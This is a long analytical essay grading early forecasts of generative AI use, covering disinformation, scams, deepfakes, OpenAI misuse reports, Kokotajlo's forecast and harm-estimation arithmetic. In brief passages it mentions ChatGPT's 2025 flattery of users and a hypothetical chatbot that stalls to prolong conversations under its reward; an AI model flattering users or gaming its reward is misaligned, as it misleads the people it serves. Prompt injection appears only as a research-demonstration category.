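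Early forecasters expected cheaper text to draw in more propagandists and to favor firms that sell propaganda. They thought campaigns could post more and might eventually use chatbots to argue with people one at a time. They expected foreign operators to make fewer mistakes of language and culture. They also expected fake accounts to become harder to catch, because investigators had often found networks of them by their identical posts, and a model can word every post differently.

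Some early experiments suggested that GPT-3 could be useful for disinformation and other misuse. In one, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics, legislators replied to both kinds equally often. In another study, propaganda articles written by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns.

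Goldstein and colleagues also worked out when a model saves money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a propagandist earns $10 an hour and can either write 10 posts in that time or check 60 that a model has written, a quarter of which are usable. Writing by hand costs $1 a post. Checking yields 15 usable posts an hour, at about 67 cents each. If generating the text costs next to nothing, the model is cheaper whenever

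*L*ᵣ / *L*ₕ > 1 / *p*

where *L*ᵣ is the number of posts a person can review in an hour, *L*ₕ the number they can write, and *p* the usable share. In the example, 6 is greater than 4. OpenAI had estimated in 2019 that GPT-2 gave a reasonable result about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. If those results were good enough for propaganda, a model already paid off for anyone who could read more than two posts in the time it took to write one.

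The formula covers only the cost of writing. Goldstein and colleagues noted that a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that the text will influence. Suppose a campaign spends $1,000 on writing and $4,000 on building up accounts, buying ads and avoiding detection. If the writing were free, the campaign's budget would fall by a fifth, but this wouldn't help it reach readers.

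"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations," published in January 2023, judged with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, but described its projections of technical progress as plausible futures rather than explicit forecasts. It listed as an unknown when the public would get a free, easy tool for generating good text. ChatGPT had been released in November 2022, before the report came out.

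That March, OpenAI published its *GPT-4 System Card*, which described the risks it had studied before releasing the model. The card reported that GPT-4 "can rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor, and that it was useful for drafting phishing emails. More than 50 outside experts had helped with the testing, but OpenAI acknowledged that its way of recruiting them probably favored risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

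### Two years of misuse on OpenAI's API

OpenAI had evidence about misuse well before it tested GPT-4. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers the first two years of its API. The company had built its rules and detection systems for the risks it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model at the time. It later stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including some it had not anticipated and others it had not expected to be so common. Examples include "spam promotions for dubious medical products" and role-play of racist fantasies.

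The forecast had also led OpenAI to cap the length of text that customers could generate, because earlier influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. A pilot study of longer text showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

The company published no counts by type of misuse and could describe only the misuse it had caught. It also reviewed what some customers planned to build, which may have kept political operators away. But a detection system designed for political text should find that text most easily, so gaps in detection are unlikely to explain why so much of the misuse it found was not political.

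### The elections of 2024

Many countries held elections in 2024, and that January the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections.

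An analysis of 78 cases of AI use in elections found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or their supporters used AI in campaign material, they seemed to want to improve the material, for example with a speech in another language. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. The other 39 cases were four financial scams and 35 attempts at political deception.

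Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, in each deceptive case, similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. The best-known case was a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the street magician who made the recording spent 20 minutes and $1 on it. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

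The cost argument works for a single recording, because a few hundred dollars is a small sum for a campaign. It would not work for 10,000 recordings, each for a different voter, which would cost about $10,000 with AI and millions with voice actors. But Kapoor and Narayanan mostly discuss single images, videos and recordings. In the American election, one project that tracked false claims found that cheap fakes, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, were seven times as common as AI-generated content. According to PolitiFact, Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, thinks AI did not drive either of two major falsehoods of the final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

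In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) had predicted something like this the year before. They argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions reads most of them, and more false stories would compete for the same group's attention.

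Simon and colleagues also argued that better fakes would not change much, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets that could use AI to improve too. Suppose someone reads 50 reliable articles for every misleading one. If AI made reliable news 10% more appealing and the person read five more reliable articles, misleading news would have to become about 500% more appealing to gain five articles as well. Simon and colleagues estimated that the increase in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger for misleading news than for reliable news. They doubted that personal tailoring would help much, because political advertising has small effects and reaching people is the expensive part.

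The 2024 record fits this argument but is a weaker test of the 2023 forecast than it looks. Goldstein and colleagues wrote about text and set images and video aside, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan's cases are largely deepfakes. A deepfake of a president makes the news, but machine-written comments under a local news story may go unnoticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have gaps, and a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which covers a longer period, has 133 entries. Simon and colleagues drew mostly on evidence from rich democracies with strong news media. PolitiFact also quotes a researcher who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties, an effect that a count of false beliefs would not capture.

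### What reported misuse consists of

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked beyond elections. They collected 191 cases of all kinds from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024, and recorded the apparent goal and tactics of each. Three of the six researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

| Goal | Share | Most common tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating opinion | 26.5% | Impersonating a real person |
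| Making money from content or services | 20.5% | Mass-producing content |
| Scams and fraud | 18.1% | Impersonating a real person |
| Research demonstrations | 14.9% | Slipping harmful instructions into a model's input |
| Harassment | 6.4% | Sexual images of real adults |

Opinion manipulation was the largest category, as the forecasts implied, but scams and money-making together made up a larger share, at 39%. Marchal and colleagues describe these figures as shares of cases, but the underlying counts add up to 249 tactics, so a case that involved several tactics counts for more.

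Bulk content production, which forecasters had worried about, was used mainly to make money. It accounted for 14 of the 51 money-making tactics, which included low-quality books on Amazon and websites that exist to carry ads, but only 5 of the 66 tactics for manipulating opinion. Those mostly involved impersonating politicians, faking events or inventing personas. About 30% of the tactics involved text, and the rest used images, audio and video.

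This evidence depends on what journalists chose to report. Marchal and colleagues warn that covert operations are probably underreported and that fakes of famous people may be overreported because they attract attention. These biases push the reported share of political misuse in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

About one tactic in eight involved sexual images of real adults or of children. Such images accounted for 12 of the 16 tactics in the harassment cases, and all the targets of non-consensual sexual images were female. Students made fake nudes of classmates to bully them, and some websites sold "undressing" as a service. OpenAI's 2019 list included no such misuse, since GPT-2 produced only text, and GPT-4's system card left image capabilities out of its scope. But the harm was already known. Goldstein and colleagues cite the journalist Rana Ayyub's 2018 account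 of a fake pornographic video meant to silence her. Simon and colleagues warned that alarm about misinformation might overshadow non-consensual pornography and scams. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* later repeated the point about election fears in general.

A convincing fake is more useful to a scammer than to a propagandist, because persuading one person who can make a payment is much easier than persuading an electorate. In one of Marchal and colleagues' cases, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call on which every colleague was fake.

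### Scammers and propagandists on ChatGPT

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the accounts it bans for misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases, including a scam from Cambodia that offered fake paid tasks, deceptive employment schemes, spam comments apparently from the Philippines, and covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. The reports show how people use the model and what they get from it, but they cannot show which misuse is most common because they are collections of examples.

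OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam aimed at young men in Indonesia. The scammers bought social media ads for a fake dating service. The ads linked to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram, where workers used ChatGPT to help press them to pay for a series of "missions". ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff and wrote daily reports on how much more each victim might pay. By the scammers' own figures, the operation may have handled hundreds of targets at once and taken in thousands of dollars a day. Other accounts posed as lawyers who recover money for fraud victims, using a fake bar association card.

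Propagandists used the model for similar office work. One account, probably in Russia, used it to write articles that appeared on African news websites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who does not seem to exist. OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles. Goldstein and colleagues had described how an earlier Russian front was exposed after its invented journalists plagiarized one another, and had expected models to remove the need for plagiarism. That part of their forecast was correct. A tip from Meta exposed the later operation, because Meta's records showed that some people running its supposedly African Facebook pages were in Russia.

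These campaigns reached few people on social media. Posts from an operation defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina typically got fewer than ten reactions each. The clearest evidence of why comes from a network linked to the Russian outlet Rybar. One of its users generated seven English tweets with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on six different accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with about 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a tiny sample, and some may have been better written than others, but their reach depended largely on who posted them.

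OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups, probably Chinese, whose material appeared on X. One posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centers were raising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs. OpenAI gave them the lowest rating on a six-step scale of how far an operation spreads. The company builds data centers and has an interest in linking criticism of them to a foreign government. Its finding that the campaign failed to spread is more credible because a larger threat would have suited its case better.

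### Refusals, takedowns and undetected operations

The small audiences might mean that defenses are working, or that investigators find only the clumsy operations. The February report has evidence on each possibility.

In October 2025 a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead despite the refusal. The user's documents described a program with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on its own computers.

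Social media companies did more, removing almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, according to the user. Of the posts that OpenAI could find, the YouTube videos had at most four views each, and the most viewed image on the art website Pixiv had 108. Platforms' defenses target accounts and distribution, which Goldstein and colleagues' cost formula left out.

Undetected operations are harder to rule out. OpenAI sees only what people type into its own products, so a propagandist who works carefully with a private model would appear in none of these reports. Some ChatGPT users also tried to hide that a model had written their text by asking it to avoid em dashes or by removing them before publishing. However, a campaign must reach many people to sway them, and outsiders can easily see widely read posts even when their origin is unclear. An operation is most likely to stay hidden where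 each message has one reader, as in private messages or conversations with a chatbot.

### Persuasion in conversation

Forecasters expected models to be persuasive as well as cheap, and early experiments supported this expectation. OpenAI cited evidence that GPT-3's appeals on politically charged issues were nearly as effective as human-written ones, and it expected GPT-4 to do better. Goldstein and colleagues thought conversation might be an important channel, because an earlier study had found that talking to a chatbot could influence people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine.

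People in such experiments have already agreed to read or listen, but a propagandist first has to win people's attention. A chatbot that people already trusted would have it. Simon and colleagues considered chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, but set the idea aside because in 2023 it was entirely speculative.

Parts of the idea are now real. In the Indonesian scam, a chatbot flirted with targets, although the scammers had to buy ads to find them and were after money. Marchal and colleagues found a handful of cases in which political actors tailored their outreach, for example with AI callers that discussed campaign issues with individual voters. These cases don't show how many people's minds a chatbot can change outside an experiment, and the influence operations in OpenAI's 2026 reports relied mainly on public posts and articles.

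### Wrong or early

The forecasters correctly predicted that people would use AI for political manipulation, which was the most common single goal in Marchal and colleagues' count, but they gave it too much attention compared with fraud, spam and sexual abuse. OpenAI anticipated much of the later misuse, including impersonation and phishing, in its 2019 list, but then built its first safeguards around political content and malware.

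Early forecasters were further off about what generative AI would be used to produce. They expected text in bulk, but the cases that drew attention involved cloned voices, faces and video. In the operations that OpenAI exposed, operators often used the model for translation, editing or office tasks. The worry about long articles was partly justified, since the Godsin articles appeared in real newspapers.

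Goldstein and colleagues correctly predicted that firms for hire would benefit. One of the Chinese groups in the June 2026 report probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients, and part of the Argentine operation came from a contractor in Pakistan. AI-generated text has not replaced the people who run the largest operations, and the Chinese program has hundreds of staff. The forecasts focused on covert operators, but Marchal and colleagues found that party staff in the United States, Canada and New Zealand also shared AI-generated scenes of urban decay during election campaigns.

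The forecast of a flood of covert propaganda was wrong about scale in 2024, and nothing that investigators have published since shows such a flood. Nobody had given a date, so one can still argue that the forecast was early. That argument is strongest for one-to-one persuasion, which political actors had barely begun to try when Marchal and colleagues collected their cases. It is weakest for networks of fake accounts, which still lack readers even though text has been nearly free to produce since at least 2023.

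The forecasters were least accurate about consequences because they looked for harm in what the public believes. The harm researchers can document fell mostly on individuals, such as the finance worker, the men in Indonesia and the girls whose classmates made fake nudes of them. Marchal and colleagues' count of sexual images ends in March 2024, before image tools improved, so it is a poor guide to how many people such abuse affects now.

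## Which kinds of forecast failed, and why

The table grades the forecasts for the seven uses on the five aspects. "Right" means the main claim has held up so far, and "partly right" means one important part of it has held up and another has not. "Not addressed" means forecasters made no claim that evidence up to late 2026 could confirm or refute.

| Forecast use | Purpose | Product | Users | Scale and timing | Consequences |
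|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing copy and images | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | Not addressed | Partly right |
| Web search | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right |
| Office jobs and customer service | Right | Partly right | Right | Not addressed | Partly right |
| Programming | Right | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right |
| Schoolwork | Partly right | Right | Right | Partly right | Partly right |
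| Advice, support and companionship | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right | Not addressed | Right |
| Disinformation and other misuse | Partly right | Wrong | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong |

Some of these grades are close calls. Forecasters expected large productivity gains in programming but overlooked security, and a stricter grader would mark that forecast wrong. The row on advice, support and companionship grades only the researchers who warned about attachment. Investors and economists left the subject out, so their whole row would be "not addressed".

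Forecasters were most accurate about what people would use generative AI for, since people took up all seven predicted uses in some form. They were least accurate about scale and timing, where no forecast was fully right, two were wrong, and three made no claim that could be checked. When predicting consequences, they often identified a real effect but were wrong about whom it would affect, as in the 2023 reports on office work.

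Forecasts of what people would use generative AI for did well partly because uses are easy to name. Sequoia Capital listed eight applications, and a longer list would have scored more hits without any penalty. A harder test is whether the lists included what people actually do with chatbots. Practical guidance, the largest topic on ChatGPT, was on none of the lists that investors, consultants and economists drew up.

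### Seven recurring errors

The same mistakes turn up in one case after another.

- Forecasters read use off capability. The 2023 ratings gave drug refill authorizations the top score, but Anthropic's researchers have never seen Claude handle one.
- They extrapolated from the first users. Jasper's early customers wanted advertising copy, but most of the people who came later wanted help with text of their own.
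- Investors, consultants and economists looked only at paid work. Most ChatGPT messages are now personal, and among users aged 66 and over only 16% concern work, according to United Nations University.
- They fitted a new tool into existing categories of software. Microsoft treated the chatbot as a better search engine and set out to win searches from Google, while people took many of their questions to ChatGPT, which also wrote their emails.
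- They held the technology fixed, or let it improve too slowly. Sequoia bet on specialist apps and misjudged how soon general models would improve.
- Security researchers reasoned from an attacker's means and gave less thought to motives and alternatives. Cheaper text did little for propagandists, who were short of readers, and more for scammers.
- People treated a small share as a small matter. Few ChatGPT messages are about relationships and feelings, but they still number tens of millions a day.

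Inferring use from capability makes forecasts too high, as with drug refills, while assuming the technology will stay the same makes them too low, as with coding agents. Discounting every forecast would therefore not correct both errors.

Forecasters in 2022 could not have had some of the information they needed, because people work out what a tool is for after they get it. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic on Claude's chat service in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, as use spread over more tasks. Long-standing users also attempted higher-value tasks and succeeded more often, although the people who stay may have been more skilled from the start.

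### Lasers, radio and sailing ships

People struggled to predict how new technologies would be used long before generative AI. In his 1996 essay *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that people are bad at foreseeing the uses even of inventions that already work. He thought the first successful launch raises new questions, mostly economic ones, such as who will want the invention and what else has to exist before they can use it. Joseph Schumpeter, an earlier economist, had assumed that the launch settles the big questions and leaves the rest to imitators.

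Lawyers at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications, a fair description of the telephone network they knew. Lasers became useful for calls only in combination with optical fiber, which was still too crude for the job in the early 1960s. The best transatlantic cable carried 138 conversations at once in 1966, and the first fiber-optic one carried 40,000 in 1988. Language models in customer service similarly depended on software that connects them to a company's own records.

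Before 1950, the prevailing view was that a few computers would satisfy the world's demand. Rosenberg partly defends this view, because hardly anyone would ever have wanted a machine like the ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, which filled a huge room and needed 18,000 vacuum tubes to work at the same time. The forecasters went wrong by judging the market for computers from that machine, without foreseeing how small, cheap and reliable later ones would be.

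Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use it to send private messages where nobody could lay a wire. David Sarnoff, who later ran the broadcaster RCA, thought it would bring news and music into every home. Marconi knew far more about the equipment than Sarnoff did, but he saw it as a substitute for the telegraph cable, much as Microsoft saw the chatbot as a better kind of search.

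Rosenberg also noticed that an old technology often improves quickly once a new one threatens it. Some of the greatest advances in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, after iron steamships had appeared. They included machinery that cut crews by two-thirds. Rosenberg acknowledges that the timing may be a coincidence. But Google's reaction to ChatGPT fits the pattern well, and Gartner's forecast that search volume would shrink made little allowance for such a reaction.

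The 2023 exposure ratings anticipated much of Claude's use, and hardly any of that use falls on tasks that the raters ruled out. Rosenberg's view of earlier technologies is therefore too strong for language models. He described decision-makers as facing "ignorance" rather than "uncertainty" about the eventual uses of the laser or the computer, because they lacked even a rough set of probabilities. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who commented on Rosenberg's essay, offers a reason why ruling things out is easier than predicting them, which is that biologists can't predict which species will evolve but can predict that a 300-pound insect would not survive.

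Luc Soete, the other commentator, pointed out that some fields are more predictable than others. Drug research involves a lot of trial and error, whereas chip designers can follow a fairly straight path toward smaller parts. A careful observer could extrapolate the abilities of language models, as with chips, but people have found uses for them more by trial and error, as with drugs. Rosenberg's own example is the beta blocker, which doctors first prescribed for two heart conditions. By the 1990s they were prescribing it for more than 20 conditions, including alcoholism, and had found most of the new uses only after the drug was on the market.

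### Edison's list

Inventors seldom write down in detail what they expect people to do with an invention, but Thomas Edison did so in *The Phonograph and Its Future* (1878), within months of building a machine that recorded sound on foil. He wrote that the machine's "main utility" would be letter-writing and other dictation. A businessman would speak a letter into the machine and post the foil, the recipient would listen to it while doing something else, and neither would need a clerk.

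Edison's other proposed uses for the phonograph included books read aloud for blind people, spelling lessons, the last words of dying relatives, talking dolls, recordings of telephone calls, and a clock that sends a lover home at ten. He listed music too. His first example was recording a friend's singing during a morning visit and playing it for guests that evening. He also imagined copies of the voice of Adelina Patti, a famous soprano, replacing the musical box.

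According to the National Park Service, Edison decided in the 1880s to sell the phonograph mainly as a dictation machine. The office model had too many controls and often went out of adjustment. In the 1890s small entrepreneurs put phonographs into coin-operated machines that played music, a market that neither Edison nor his rivals had thought practical, and the industry turned to selling recordings. The Library of Congress also describes this shift from office machine to popular entertainment. Edison's talking doll, a later product, failed because it broke easily.

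Edison's list included music, the use that won out, and audiobooks, but he ranked the uses wrongly. One reason may be that he judged the machine by the use he had already chosen for it, dictating letters. The recordings lost some of the quality of the voice, which Edison called "a non-essential in the practical application of the apparatus". Voice quality is essential to a song, though not to a business letter. Sequoia's investors made a similar choice 144 years later, when they began their list with businesses that need a lot of text.

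Edison's forecast and the language model forecasts both suggest that a knowledgeable person can list most of the important uses of a technology. Predicting which uses will matter most, and to whom, is much harder, and forecasters tend to rank them according to the customers they already have in mind.

### A forecast written year by year

Most of the forecasts from 2022 and 2023 started from a market, an occupation or a threat. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT's release, went year by year instead. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued in the same way to 2026. He admitted to making up a good deal and expected reality to diverge from his account quickly.

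Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly, mostly for help with things. They would ask whether to wear shorts, have the chatbot order toothpaste, and check that a cover letter sounded professional. The usage studies classify such requests as practical guidance, a task for an agent, and editing the user's own text. Most people would also have a few open-ended conversations for fun, and many would come to treat the chatbot as a friend. The essay also correctly predicted that personal assistants and entertainment chatbots would merge by 2026. Sequoia's essay, published a year later, described the everyday user much less accurately.

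Kokotajlo also described a company that trains a chatbot to prolong conversations, finds it stalling, and changes the reward. OpenAI had similar trouble with user ratings in 2025, except that the fix in the essay is quick and easy.

The essay's misses are large too. In it, Russia and others flood social media with machine-written propaganda by 2024, American political campaigns train models to shift opinion, and by 2026 the internet has split into territories with their own censorship and slant. The essay doesn't mention schoolwork, and it mentions programming for users only briefly, as an assistant's ability to build a personal website. Kokotajlo also wrote that by 2024 chatbots would have won over most of the people who enjoy them and that growth would slow, but ChatGPT alone now has more than a billion users.

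*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) breaks the forecast for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions, of which a reader judged 19 correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong. The share judged correct fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. Predictions about technology seemed to do better than predictions about society, and the claim about slowing growth was among those that looked furthest off. The reader spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, so someone else might grade several predictions differently.

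Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was more generous about Kokotajlo's earlier forecast: "He got it all right." It listed the dates of two events and the rise in propaganda as exceptions. The post introduced his next forecast, so its writer had a reason to be enthusiastic.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo to grade his own essay. Kokotajlo was pleased with his prediction about assistants but said he had basically missed on propaganda, though he thought its effect might be larger than anyone can see. He had also expected assistants to play video games with their users, as a friend would. Processing a game's images turned out to be very expensive, and the feature would have brought in little money. Kokotajlo said he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business side.

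Kokotajlo got so much right, he told Collier, by looking at the existing technology and asking what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text can become one that chats. A model that chats can write notes to itself while it works on a problem, and several such models can check one another's work. He felt he had been lucky with the exact years.

Kokotajlo wrote his forecast one year at a time, which forced him to let the technology change. He therefore avoided the error in Sequoia's forecast of specialist apps. He was describing the world in general, so he had no reason to stop at paid work. He did well where the next step depended on AI developers, who had good reason to take it, and worse where it depended on governments, political parties or readers, whose wishes he had to guess. He used the same method to forecast propaganda, with less success, as he did to forecast assistants,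 so the method alone can't explain what he got right.

A chain of guesses is also fragile. If each of five yearly steps has an 80% chance of being roughly right, given that the one before was, the whole story has a chance of

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The essay still got the main development right, from chatbots to assistants, which is some evidence of skill. But it is a single essay, and people discuss it because it did well. Thane (2025) asked whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found the story a rather boring default. If so, the credit belongs to a small community that followed the technology closely, and the year-by-year format mattered less. Answering this would require other detailed stories from 2021. Kokotajlo had challenged his critics to write one, but none of these assessments compares his essay with a rival.

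### Is the grading fair?

Many forecasters could object that they claimed only potential and gave no dates. For that reason, their forecasts are graded "not addressed" on scale and timing, which leaves only four forecasts with any other grade. The finding that scale is the hardest part to forecast therefore rests on those four cases and on the fact that so many well-informed people avoided the question.

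A forecast with a date can still fail to predict usage if it covers only what AI will be able to do. Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own now, and what share it would be able to do in a year. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that nearly six in ten chose a higher band for next year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks. Even if they are right, their employers may use AI for much less.

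Another objection is that anyone who picks forecasts afterwards will pick the entertaining failures. Soete raised it against Rosenberg, suggesting that historians study technologies whose effects surprised people and neglect those that did what everyone expected. The seven uses here do include some successes, such as the teachers' predictions about schoolwork and the 2023 ranking of office tasks. But the selection distorts the table in another way, because all seven are uses that people took up, so the column for purposes was unlikely to contain a "wrong". Including a forecast use that few people have so far taken up, such as Kokotajlo's video game companion, would have added one. The remedy is to fix the set of claims before looking at the results, or at least to grade every claim in a document, as the reader who split Kokotajlo's essay into 35 predictions did.

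Forecasts can also change what happens. Investment might have made the forecast of specialist writing apps come true, but money did not protect Jasper from a free chatbot. Warnings about disinformation more plausibly changed the outcome. OpenAI banned propagandists' accounts and social media companies deleted fake ones, partly because researchers had warned them, and some propaganda would probably have reached more people without this monitoring. The forecast of the scale of disinformation may therefore be rated "wrong" partly because the warning worked.

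The grades also favor warnings that people ignored. The researchers who foresaw emotional dependence are graded "right" on consequences partly because OpenAI was not testing its chatbot for sycophancy. If the company had acted on the warnings in 2021, there might be less harm, and the same researchers might now look alarmist.

Finally, the usage data used to grade the forecasts are incomplete, and the gaps affect some columns more than others. Anthropic now concedes that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. In its survey, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things. Anyone who inferred Claude's users from its tasks would miss most of the managers. The survey is biased toward frequent users, so the true gap could be smaller.

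The grades for schoolwork and search depend little on this problem, because surveys and Google's own results support them. The marketing grade depends on it most. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) lists content creation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks on ChatGPT, but that series leaves out the business accounts where a marketing department would do most of its work. If figures from those accounts showed heavy use by marketing teams, the grade for users in the first row would have to change from "wrong" to "partly right".

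## What the record means for anticipating risks that come from use

An AI company can measure some dangers before releasing a model. It can have the model attack a practice network, or ask biologists whether the model's answers would help a novice make a pathogen. These tests measure what the model can do, but the size of a risk that comes from use also depends on who uses the model, how, and how widely, which no laboratory test can measure. ChatGPT's flattery in 2025, for example, was dangerous because hundreds of millions of people used the chatbot and a small fraction of them were vulnerable.

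### A rough estimate of harm

Four numbers are enough for a first estimate:

expected harm = users × share who use it that way × rate of harm × severity

The share is the fraction of users who use the system in the risky way. The rate is the fraction of those users who are harmed over some period, and the severity is the average size of the harm.

Consider a personal agent that can spend its user's money. With invented numbers, the company expects 2 million users in the first year and thinks 5% of them will let the agent buy things. In its tests, the agent makes mistakes that would cost 2% of those buyers an average of $100 that they cannot get back. The expected loss is

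2,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × $100 = $200,000

Suppose 10 million people sign up instead, and a quarter of them let the agent buy things. The loss is now

10,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.02 × $100 = $5,000,000

This is 25 times the first estimate, although the agent makes mistakes no more often than it did in the tests. Testing helped the company estimate the rate and severity of mistakes, but the company had to guess the other two numbers.

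Past forecasters did worst on those two. Their largest errors were probably in the number of users, since ChatGPT now has about 17,000 weekly users for every customer of Jasper, the leading AI writing app of 2022. They also misjudged the share, expecting too much use by propagandists and too little by people at home. They did better on the other two factors, and the warnings about emotional attachment predicted fairly accurately what would go wrong for the people affected.

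The formula is crude in other ways. Early customers who hand over a credit card may be more careful than later ones, so the rate can rise as the number of users grows. An average also treats 50,000 people losing $100 each the same as one person losing $5 million. And the formula counts only harm to users, although an agent that buys, books and sends messages deals with many other people.

### Listing uses before release

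Researchers have built several tools to help developers anticipate uses and harms. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes one for people who build apps by writing prompts. When someone writes a prompt for, say, an English-to-French translator, a symbol warns of possible risks. Clicking it opens a sidebar with related news articles and a language model's suggestions of possible uses and harms. The builder can then open another window to work through who might be affected and how.

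*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to list possible uses of a technology and sort them by risk level under the European Union's AI Act. In a test on facial recognition, 25 AI practitioners rated the uses as realistic and the risk levels as 94.5% accurate. The practitioners had not come across many of the uses before but thought people were likely to adopt them.

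*Particip-AI* (2024) describes a survey method in which members of the public imagine uses for two versions of AI that differ in capability. They then consider the benefits, the harms from misuse or failure, and the consequences of never developing the system. Lay people may be better than consultants at thinking of uses outside paid work, which most early lists lacked.

All three methods help with naming uses, the part of forecasting that people already did best. A list of uses does not show how common each will be. The practitioners' view that people would adopt the uses *ExploreGen* suggested is an opinion, like investors' view of copywriting apps. Farsight's news articles can only cover harms that have already happened and been reported.

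A list of possible uses takes little effort to make and can still lead a company to prepare for something it would have overlooked. The list would be more useful if it included an expected share for each use, which the company could compare with its logs six months after release. The shares matter because a company can misjudge how common a use will be, as OpenAI did when it expected more of the misuse of its first API to be political.

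### Releasing in stages

A company can also learn how people use a product by releasing it to a small group first. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases, for subscribers to its $100-a-month Pro plan. Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that OpenAI limited the release because the agents need a lot of computing power and because a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, OpenAI tested Dots with some subscribers to the $20 Plus plan in November and opened it to all Plus subscribers on December 2.

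The weakness of this method is that the first users differ from later ones. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described its Pro users to reporters as "the power user audience" and said it had worked with them to make Dots more reliable. People who pay $100 a month to try new software probably notice more of an agent's mistakes than most people would. Codex also started with software developers and then grew fastest among other people.

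A small release can also miss rare harms entirely. Suppose that *n* purchases go by without a particular kind of accident. The highest accident rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with that record solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Suppose a trial of 100,000 purchases produces no accidents. The true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which would mean 3,000 accidents a year at 100 million purchases a year. The trial would have ruled out a common problem but not a rare one that would harm thousands of people.

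Staged release works only if the company measures the right thing at each stage. OpenAI ran a small trial of a flattering update in April 2025 and took the results as favorable because people came back more often.

Regulation sometimes creates a staged release by accident. Dots reached Europe about two months after the United States because, Ortiz reports, regulatory approvals took extra time. Europeans therefore got the agents after others had tried them, although nobody had planned the delay as a way to learn from earlier use.

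### What usage logs miss

After releasing a product, a company can search its logs for uses that nobody listed beforehand, as Anthropic does with Clio. This is the best way to correct a wrong guess about a use's share of total usage. But it has four blind spots, and personal agents make some of them larger.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker has no logs of its use. A Chinese influence operation ran its own models on its own computers, and OpenAI learned about it only because an operator also asked ChatGPT for help in 2025.

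OpenAI's public data also leave out business accounts. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announces that Dots are on by default for large companies' accounts, so this gap will widen.

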